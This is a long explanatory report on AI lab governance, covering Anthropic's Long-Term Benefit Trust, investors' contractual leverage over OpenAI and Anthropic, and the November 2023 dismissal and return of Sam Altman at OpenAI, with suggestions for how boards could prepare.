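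The failsafe that Morley and colleagues describe, which lets a supermajority of shareholders act without the trustees, is in the trust agreement rather than the charter. Anthropic's 2023 announcement confirms that shareholders have this power. Shareholders who can rewrite the trust agreement presumably don't need to override Class T in the charter, because they could change who controls the share or what its holder must do with it.

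So shareholders can act without the trustees, although the charter alone does not let them. The size of the supermajority in the trust agreement cannot be inferred from the charter's 85%. Anthropic had not published that agreement when loops wrote in October.

The October filing created Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. The stock has no economic rights and can vote "only on certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The filing sets out the terms under "Our Governance Structure and Its Goals" and "Description of Capital Stock", and anyone assessing the Trust should compare those pages with the final charter.

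One advantage of requiring employees' support is that neither outside investors nor the founders can abolish the Trust by themselves. Staff also know more than most shareholders about how the company handles dangerous models, and they might refuse to help remove a check they considered necessary. But employees usually own ordinary shares too, so a delayed release may cost them money. They may also be loyal to the chief executive whom the Trust's directors are trying to restrain. At OpenAI in 2023, a staff revolt helped return Sam Altman to office after the board dismissed him. Class E could give Anthropic's employees a formal vote in a similar dispute.

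A few other documents and events could limit the Trust:

- The voting agreement to which the Trust appears to be a party might bind the trustees to choose directors in a particular way, though loops had no evidence that it did.
- Anthropic and some long-standing shareholders can ask a court to enforce the Trust's terms. AI Lab Watch first suspected that this was a way to control the trustees. The post's author later wrote, in a comment, that an independent person had called it a normal feature of Delaware law that matters only if the trustees break the rules. He had not confirmed this.
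- Class T might disappear or pass to someone with no commitment to the mission. Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Those provisions leave directors wide discretion, so they would not replace a trustee who could dismiss a careless board.

### How the Trust has used its power

The trustees have been slow to use their main power. AI Lab Watch understood that they would elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce Kreps's election until May 2024. The Trust was also short of members at the time, and later that year it still had not replaced Matheny or Christiano.

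The longest delay came after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024. If loops is right about which directors the Trust chose, its fourth serving director, Narasimhan, joined 17 months later, in April 2026. Kreps left the following month, so the Trust's appointees held a majority for a few weeks at most before dropping to half the board. The seat was still empty more than four months later.

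Defenders reply that the charter set no deadline for appointments and that a careful search takes time. A good candidate may have to sell shares in a competitor first, and a hurried choice could do more harm than an empty seat. These are fair explanations for a gap of a few months but less convincing ones for 17 months, especially since Anthropic phased in the Trust partly because it expected checks to matter more as the company matured and affected society more deeply.

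The gap coincided with an important change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company tests more capable models and what safeguards they need. Anthropic has consulted the Trust about changes to this policy, which the board approves, and has given the trustees reports on models' capabilities and safeguards before release. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic will unilaterally accept outside evaluators inside the company, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

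The trustees' advice in February does not appear to be public. They may have supported the change, since a pause by one lab could let less careful competitors get ahead. If they opposed it, they could not have relied on their directors to stop it. Narasimhan had not yet joined, so the Trust's appointees held at most half the seats, although the trustees had been entitled to a majority for 15 months.

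The directors they chose are mostly experienced executives. Hastings is now the lead independent director, and the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, as KSL reported. Narasimhan has relevant experience as chief executive of Novartis, which must show regulators that its drugs are safe before selling them. But none of the Trust's four appointees is known mainly for work on AI safety. A director without that background may have trouble judging whether a test result justifies delaying a release, and would then depend on the managers who want it to go ahead.

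Outsiders can see little of the Trust's role, even in the choice of Liddell. Anthropic did not say in its announcement that the Trust had appointed him, and loops worked it out by eliminating the other seats.

### Whether the Trust has real power

AI Lab Watch obtained the charter while investigating whether the Trust might be powerless, and reported that all of its earlier concerns still stood in some form. It expected most of Anthropic and its shareholders' power over the Trust to come from the unpublished trust agreement, especially from their right to enforce it. It was also concerned about the voting thresholds and tried to work out who held enough votes to meet them, but gave up because public information did not show which investors' shares carried votes. It still tentatively concluded that the thresholds were very reasonable. It kept asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement,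 or to let an independent reader see it and report any serious problems.

Anthropic defends the override on the grounds that the Trust is an experiment. The company wrote in 2023 that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". Few people get such a structure right at the first attempt, so shareholders needed a way to correct a bad design, and Anthropic made the required supermajorities rise as the Trust grew stronger. This is a reasonable case for having an override, but not for preventing the public from checking the trust agreement. Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether the override is a failsafe for emergencies or an ordinary means of control.

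The Trust appears to have substantial legal power. It can elect four of seven directors, and those four could dismiss the chief executive without any shareholder's permission. Stokel-Walker (2026) also notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the structure would require agreement from several parties.

It is less certain that the trustees would use this power against Anthropic's leaders. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders were involved in choosing the first trustees, which could help preserve the mission or make the Trust less independent. Because trustees choose their successors, a preference for people on good terms with management could last long after the first trustees leave.

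Frazier also saw no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board can still intervene through its general authority over the company, but only if the directors learn of the danger in time. If managers decide alone and report afterwards, the Trust's majority may never vote on the release.

The Trust loosens one ordinary check on management. Because it controls a majority of board seats, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need an independent committee for board nominations and corporate governance. KSL reported that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She now helps oversee how the board governs itself, though the trustees still make the final choice for the board seats they control.

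Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its present membership supports that description. Anthropic's share filing described trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four serving in October covered the last three areas well, but none had become known for work on AI safety. Christiano had, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

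Anthropic can answer that AI raises many issues beyond technical safety. When Bernanke joined, Daniela Amodei said his experience would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies. An economist or a national security expert may also be better than an AI researcher at standing up to a powerful chief executive. The trustees could hire advisers to provide the technical expertise they lack. Some critics would go further and give the trust its own staff, at least one full-time trustee, and an Anthropic safety researcher who reports directly to the trustees and whom the company cannot dismiss.

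These questions will matter more as the founders leave. Their Class F share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board will also split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, so outside shareholders would need several annual elections to replace the directors they elect.

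## Binding investors by contract

Anthropic's trustees can choose directors who would delay a dangerous model, but they cannot fund the delay or provide the computing power to test the model. A few very large companies supply the money and computing power, on terms set mostly in share purchase agreements, licences and supply contracts. A lab's board negotiates these agreements separately from the lab's charter.

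### What investors ask for

| Term | What the investor gets | Does it involve a vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares | A say in electing directors and approving major changes | Yes |
| Board seat | A director who takes part in the board's decisions | Yes |
| Observer seat | A person who attends board meetings but cannot vote | No |
| Veto | The power to block a named step, such as a change of legal form | Only a power to refuse |
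| Exclusivity | A promise that the lab will buy computing power from, or sell its models through, the investor alone | No |
| Intellectual property licence | The right to use the lab's models or methods in the investor's own products | No |
| Computing supply | Control of chips and data centres that the lab needs | No |
| Conditions on future money | The right to hold back a payment until the lab meets a target | No |

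An investor can give up the first two and still have a lot of influence. Microsoft never had a vote on OpenAI's board. It offered jobs to OpenAI's staff during the crisis of November 2023, and afterwards had an observer on the board until it gave up the seat in July 2024. Its licence and its role as OpenAI's main supplier of computing power mattered far more.

In a January 2025 report, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, examined three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the investors had obtained rights to revenue, consultation and some forms of control and exclusivity. The labs also had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it expensive for a lab to change supplier and could give the investor sensitive technical and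 business information.

Filings from 2026 show that promised spending far exceeds the investments. Amazon reported investing $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, about six times as much.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and later raised the total to $13 billion. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, according to the 2019 announcement quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

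Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights were to end when OpenAI built AGI. This term made OpenAI's 2019 plan to keep AGI with the nonprofit part of the contract. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built AGI, according to AI Productivity, a technology site. The OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 statement of principles, defined AGI but did not say how to test for it.

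This safeguard was stronger on paper than in practice. A board that distrusted Microsoft with a very powerful system could have withdrawn the system by making a declaration, but it would have been cutting off the company that supplied its computers, based on a definition that lawyers could dispute for years.

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test for AGI, The Information reported in December 2024. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. A cap of 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion investment would have allowed far more, so the caps on its later investments were presumably much lower.

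This test measured earning power rather than what the technology could do. Microsoft would have kept its rights even to a system that outperformed people at most work, if that system could not yet earn enough. The clause would have taken effect only once OpenAI could afford to pay its early investors in full, so it protected those investors better than the public.

Microsoft was one of the parties with power to block OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalisation, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Microsoft consented in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake worth $135 billion. Under those terms, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, so the board could no longer end Microsoft's rights by itself. A verified declaration would also have less effect on those rights, because Microsoft could use OpenAI's models until 2032,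 including any built after OpenAI reached AGI, as *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* explains.

Early in 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not go to court, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it had not changed. On 27 April they announced another agreement, which appears to have removed both the definition and the process.

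| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032; exclusive until AGI | Until 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until 2030, or until the panel verified AGI if that came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue until the panel verified AGI | The same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |
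| Where OpenAI can sell its models | Access for other companies' software only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally launch first on Azure |
| Where OpenAI can buy computing power | Microsoft lost its right of first refusal | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |

Microsoft (2026) described the revenue payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft both took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. A small part of the clause might survive in the rule on research methods, which the announcement doesn't address. For models and products, an OpenAI declaration of AGI would no longer affect Microsoft's licence.

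In return, OpenAI can now sell through Microsoft's competitors, and Amazon had completed its $50 billion investment by the end of July, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. But the clause was meant to benefit humanity, and OpenAI and Microsoft, as the parties to the contract, could trade it away whenever they both preferred something else.

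### SoftBank's deadline

In spring 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI would receive $10 billion first and the other $30 billion by the end of the year. The second payment could shrink to $10 billion if OpenAI had not adopted a new legal structure without caps on investors' returns by 31 December 2025. This put pressure on OpenAI to restructure, because half of the total investment depended on it.

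OpenAI's investors could not elect or remove the nonprofit's directors, but under SoftBank's terms, it would cost $20 billion if those directors kept the old structure. According to Obsolete, OpenAI might have had to repay $26.6 billion in investment, including other investors' money. SoftBank approved its remaining $22.5 billion in October, as the restructuring went through.

It is hard to tell how much the deadline changed the result, because OpenAI's leaders wanted to restructure anyway. They told California's attorney general that "many potential investors" had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the nonprofit's control. The deadline, which they had accepted themselves, also gave them an argument for quick approval. Zingales, one of the economists who described amoral drift, disagreed that OpenAI needed to restructure, arguing that a cap on returns of 100 times the investment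 did not really limit its ability to raise money.

Investors may attach conditions to their money, and a lab can refuse those conditions. OpenAI, however, agreed to this deadline before the attorneys general had decided whether to object. The nonprofit's board then had nine months to judge whether lifting the caps served its mission, and OpenAI stood to lose a very large sum if the board decided to keep them.

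### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Anthropic gave its largest strategic investors fewer formal rights. DatacenterDynamics reported that, according to court documents from 2025, Google owned 14% of the company but had no votes, board seats or observer rights. The Class N shares that Google and Amazon now hold also carry almost no votes.

The two companies can each waive their own ownership limits, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The limits therefore give the lab little protection against either investor. Amazon's limit is 12%, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) puts its projected stake at 14.7%. Amazon may have waived the limit, or the contract may count shares differently.

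Loans that the limits prevent from converting into shares remain as interest-free debt. When Anthropic filed to go public, Amazon held $6.2 billion of these loans. When they fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the amount from what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements.

| Subject | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership limit | 12% | 14.99% |
| Shares bought under spring 2026 agreements | $5 billion | $10 billion |
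| Further money | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion tied to computing capacity | Up to $20 billion or $30 billion, depending on the source, tied partly to revenue |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) gave the higher figure for Google. Rijo (2026) read the contracts and gave the same figure in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Zinner took the lower figure from the share prospectus. He adds that the amount falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public offering, and Google agreed to buy about that much.

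Google can defer money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic says it has exceeded them in the past. It blacked out the targets in the published contracts, along with the amounts of capacity that release Amazon's money, so outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic could delay a model before putting a payment at risk. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says Amazon's credit opens when Amazon itself delivers computing capacity. If so, Amazon has a different kind of influence, because building late would delay both the computers and the money.

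Anthropic must pay the minimums even if it uses less capacity. It owes Microsoft, another shareholder and supplier, at least $44.9 billion. This brings the minimum total for the three companies to $276.2 billion, about 31% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic can leave these agreements only if the supplier fails to fix a serious breach, but it can cancel any Microsoft capacity that is never delivered.

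Broadcom, a chip company, leases equipment to Anthropic and agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of rent payments. The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt.

The cloud companies also help to sell Claude through their online marketplaces, which brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each an investor, customer, distributor and competitor. A dispute with one of them could therefore affect Anthropic's funding, computing supply and sales at the same time.

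### A worked example

Suppose an investor owns 14% of a lab, has no votes, and supplies 700 of the 1,000 megawatts of computing power the lab uses. After a worrying test, the board wants to hold back a new model for six months. The lab's revenue in that time would be $14 billion with the new model and $10 billion without it. Its contracts set minimum payments for computing power, so it must pay $8 billion for that in either case. It must also pay $5 billion for everything else. The investor has promised the lab another $5 billion if revenue reaches $12 billion, and may choose to pay even if it doesn't.

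| $ billion over six months | Release now | Delay; investor pays anyway | Delay; investor withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Revenue | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Computing power | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Other costs | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| New money from the investor | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cash at the end | 8 | 4 | −1 |

The lab can afford to lose $4 billion in sales, but not the investor's payment as well. The investor can therefore block the delay without casting a vote or breaking a promise. It may not even need to make a threat, since the directors can work this out before they meet. They could delay if the lab had started with more than $3 billion, or if someone else would lend it the missing $1 billion.

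Cash would not replace lost computing power so quickly. Suppose the lab needs 400 megawatts to serve its customers and uses the other 600 for research. If the investor's supply contract ended and the lab found no replacement, it would have 300 megawatts left. It would have to stop all research, including safety tests, and still turn away a quarter of customer demand.

Anthropic is far richer than this imaginary lab. Sean reports that it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, nearly twice the commitments due over the following year. Even before its public offering, it could have met those commitments without any revenue. For now, Google or Amazon probably could not force Anthropic to release a model by threatening to withhold their next payment.

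Anthropic's supply of computing power is less secure. It agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and SpaceXAI also makes competing models. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Zinner reports that the full capacity would cost about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's average monthly bill for all computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The short notice period lets Anthropic drop a large expense if demand falls, but it also lets a competitor withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power.

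### Whether contracts can outweigh dependence

Contracts have kept investors out of some important decisions, such as the choice of Anthropic's directors. Long supply agreements can also protect a lab, because a supplier that stopped deliveries over a disagreement about safety would risk being sued for breach of contract. Anthropic also buys from several suppliers. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks this gives it more room for error than a smaller lab has, though he distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that already has power and permits.

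Suppliers need the labs as well, and one that cut off OpenAI or Anthropic would seriously harm itself. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, as Prior (2026) reported in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, and Corden (2026) put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for roughly half of the $2 trillion in future orders at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information.

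A company that has built data centres for a lab wants the lab to use and pay for them, so it is unlikely to cut the lab off suddenly. But a cautious board still has reason to worry, because the company earns money from the lab's spending as well as from its profits, and so has more reason than an ordinary shareholder to press for fast growth. Critics of these partnerships have a stronger case when they warn about this pressure than when they warn that a supplier might turn off the computers.

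OpenAI's experience also suggests that a second supplier may protect a lab better than a contract clause. The AGI clause was the boldest limit that any lab placed on an investor, but it grew weaker at each known renegotiation until no certain limit remained. Over the same period, OpenAI freed itself from Microsoft's exclusive rights, helped by other companies that were eager to sell it computing power and buy its shares. It made new commitments in return for some of that freedom. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $250 billion of promised spending on Azure from October 2025 alone, and finds no published cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts.

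A lab could negotiate terms that address the problem more directly. It might ask an investor to suspend revenue targets while the board holds back a model on safety grounds, or ask a supplier for a year's notice instead of 90 days. It could also keep enough cash to get through a delay without the next payment. An investor would worry that managers might blame weak sales on safety, so it would probably want an outside evaluator to confirm the reason for the delay.

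## Removing a chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

A cautious board needs a chief executive who keeps it informed and carries out its decisions. Its strongest remedy against one who doesn't is dismissal. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night, it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving.

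Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in spring 2026. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, as Microsoft's law firm Dechert (2026) reported, but by then many of the participants' messages and much of their sworn testimony had become public through the case.

### The board's power on paper

OpenAI's nonprofit board could appoint and dismiss the chief executive of the whole organisation, including the capped-profit company, and it chose its own new members. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

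The board had six members in November 2023, including Altman and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors without equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

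Those four could outvote Altman and Brockman only because several other directors had recently left. According to his October 2025 testimony (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The directors had tried to fill the empty seats but could not agree on whom to add. Some wanted an AI safety expert, while Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups, according to Toner's testimony in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026).

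No investor had a vote on the dismissal. Microsoft's 2019 agreement let it block mergers, a dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure, but the rights GeekWire describes from court filings did not include a say over the chief executive. Employees had equity without votes, but they could resign and Microsoft could hire them.

### The five days

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They told Murati that night. On Friday she warned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon.

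The board published its explanation immediately. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job, but it gave no examples. Brockman lost his board seat and was supposed to remain at the company, but he resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a handful of other researchers.

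By Saturday Altman was talking to the board about coming back. Microsoft's lawyers spent the day preparing a new subsidiary that could employ him and his colleagues, with papers ready to file on Monday morning.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other first. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei in which Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. He strongly opposed the merger. The other directors were more favourable, and Toner later called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Microsoft could probably have blocked it under the 2019 agreement.

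Murati had moved to rehire Altman. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and repeated that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Nadella announced that night that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and members of their team. He later extended the offer to all of OpenAI's staff. Microsoft estimated that matching their pay and equity would cost about $25 billion, or $29 billion if it also paid for Sutskever's vested shares.

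More than 750 employees then signed a letter to the board, threatening to leave for Microsoft. They wrote that the way the directors had dismissed Altman had "undermined our mission and company". Murati signed first. Sutskever, who had signed Altman's dismissal four days earlier, had added his name by Monday morning. He testified that he had changed his mind because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed".

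On Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. He would also face an internal investigation (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

Altman had discussed possible directors with Microsoft before agreeing. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* also found that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, considered Summers too risky, but Altman accepted him. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Legally it could, since the outgoing directors appointed the new ones,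 but by then Microsoft was offering jobs to OpenAI's entire staff, which made it hard for the directors to refuse.

### What the directors said they had learned

The directors' later testimony describes repeated failures to tell them the truth, with no single incident that decided the matter. McCauley confirmed six examples in her deposition, according to Heath. Half concerned a safety board that reviewed models before release:

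- Altman had said that this safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without its review.
- He had said that OpenAI's legal department thought a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a review.

McCauley also said that Altman had been slow to add a safety expert to the board and had not told the board about the release of ChatGPT, which she and Toner discovered from screenshots on Twitter. The sixth example concerned Toner, who had published a paper in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman claimed that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, but McCauley denied having said so.

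Toner also described incidents that affected the board's independence. Altman had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he was supposedly a director with no financial interest in the company. In April 2023 he and Brockman tried to remove D'Angelo over a conflict of interest that, in Toner's view, did not meet the standard the board had agreed on. She suspected that they really objected to his closer oversight. Altman also proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director he expected to return to the board. He dropped the idea after the independent directors objected.

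Sutskever collected evidence for the independent directors in a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it by disappearing email and did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his removal "disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

The memo was weak evidence for some of its specific charges. Sutskever had not spoken to several people it named as witnesses, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He testified that second-hand knowledge should have led to further investigation. He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. When he testified, Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed it was probably paying his lawyers, but these admissions also reflected badly on him.

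The general complaint had better support. Murati testified from her own experience that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Yet she had wanted him to stay. She thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026).

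### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). He regretted what he called misunderstandings and described his dismissal as an "incredible betrayal". He said ChatGPT was released as a research preview built on existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release.

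In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024:

- The old board had acted within its broad discretion, and its public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons.
- The cause was a loss of trust. The lawyers ruled out worries about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.
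- The board had acted quickly, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.
- It had not expected its decision to destabilise the company.
- Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

The new board endorsed Sam Altman's return and gave him back his board seat. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

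OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. McCauley doubted that Taylor, who served on the committee with Summers, could be impartial, because Altman had known him for a long time and had earlier proposed him as a director. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence. Altman had also taken some risk by agreeing to the inquiry. Smith had warned him that Summers, whom Smith called "mercurial", would be deciding his future.

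The finding on safety appears to conflict with McCauley's list. They can both be correct if the directors objected to being misinformed about safety reviews but did not think any particular model was dangerous. The dispute still affected safety, because a board that can't rely on what it hears about reviews can't tell whether a model is dangerous. The finding "did not mandate removal" also gives Altman only weak support, since directors may replace a chief executive simply because they no longer trust him, without proof of misconduct that would compel a dismissal.

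### Why a valid dismissal failed

Altman acknowledged on a podcast in 2024 that the board had the legal power to dismiss him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called its own kind of governance failure. One reason it didn't work was that employees had a financial stake in his return. Thrive Capital and possibly other investors had offered to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that the offer was due to close in early December and the buyers had not yet sent the money, so employees stood to lose a great deal if Altman did not return.

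The table shows the choices facing an employee with shares to sell.

| Outcome | Job | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at OpenAI without Altman | Insecure if most colleagues leave | The sale probably fails and the shares may lose most of their value |
| Resigns with no offer | Must find another | The same losses, and any unvested equity is probably gone |
| Moves to Microsoft | Continues with the same colleagues | Microsoft had estimated the cost of matching them |
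| Altman returns to OpenAI | Continues | The sale can go ahead |

Many employees found the last outcome the most attractive, and signing the letter made it more likely. Each signature also made staying without Altman look riskier to everyone else. Even an employee who thought the directors were right about Altman had these reasons to sign.

Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus for us" because it gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said he had wanted to keep the team from scattering to competitors, but his offer could put pressure on the board whatever his motive.

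Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff also weakened the board's argument that its mission could justify letting the company be destroyed. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever recalled, that it would be consistent. Her position had some basis, since a charity's purpose can require it to close a business. But Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology, and if the staff moved there, much the same work would continue under a company with no duty to the charity's mission. The directors could then lose control of the work without making it any safer.

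The directors had also not secured a successor to Altman. Murati's complaints had helped persuade them to act, but she would not explain this to her team, and she told the board she didn't want the interim post unless it could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Shear, the board's next choice, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

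The board had no public case to counter Altman's account. McCauley heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". The directors had given staff only one vague sentence of explanation, and Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". Nadella never got a more specific explanation either, and dismissed the board's handling of the affair as "amateur city". Other investors pushed for Altman's return, and some considered suing the directors, as Beltran (2023) reported.

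### Preparing to use the power

A board in the same position would need to do most of the following before it dismissed a chief executive.

1. Obtain information independently. The board should hear regularly from safety staff, lawyers and other executives without the chief executive present. OpenAI's directors relied heavily on Murati and Sutskever, so their case weakened when both changed sides.

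2. Fill the empty seats. After Sutskever changed his mind, the other three directors could still outvote him, but they had lost the only one who worked at OpenAI. A larger board would have depended less on one person's resolve and could have included someone who had handled such a dismissal before.

3. Test the evidence and hear the other side. Outside lawyers should interview first-hand witnesses, and the chief executive should have a chance to answer. Sutskever feared that Altman would use any warning to stop the process. A board could reduce that risk by placing the chief executive on paid leave when the inquiry becomes known, though staff might revolt against a suspension too.

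4. Find a successor who has seen the evidence and will defend the decision publicly. Employees are more likely to stay if someone they trust is ready to lead them. The board needs a second candidate as well, in case the first withdraws.

5. Write a detailed explanation in advance. Lawyers may advise directors to say little, because a specific accusation invites a libel suit. The board can still prepare a few documented examples that it is willing to publish, and a fuller briefing for senior staff and investors. Without these, people will judge the decision mainly by how much they like the person dismissed.

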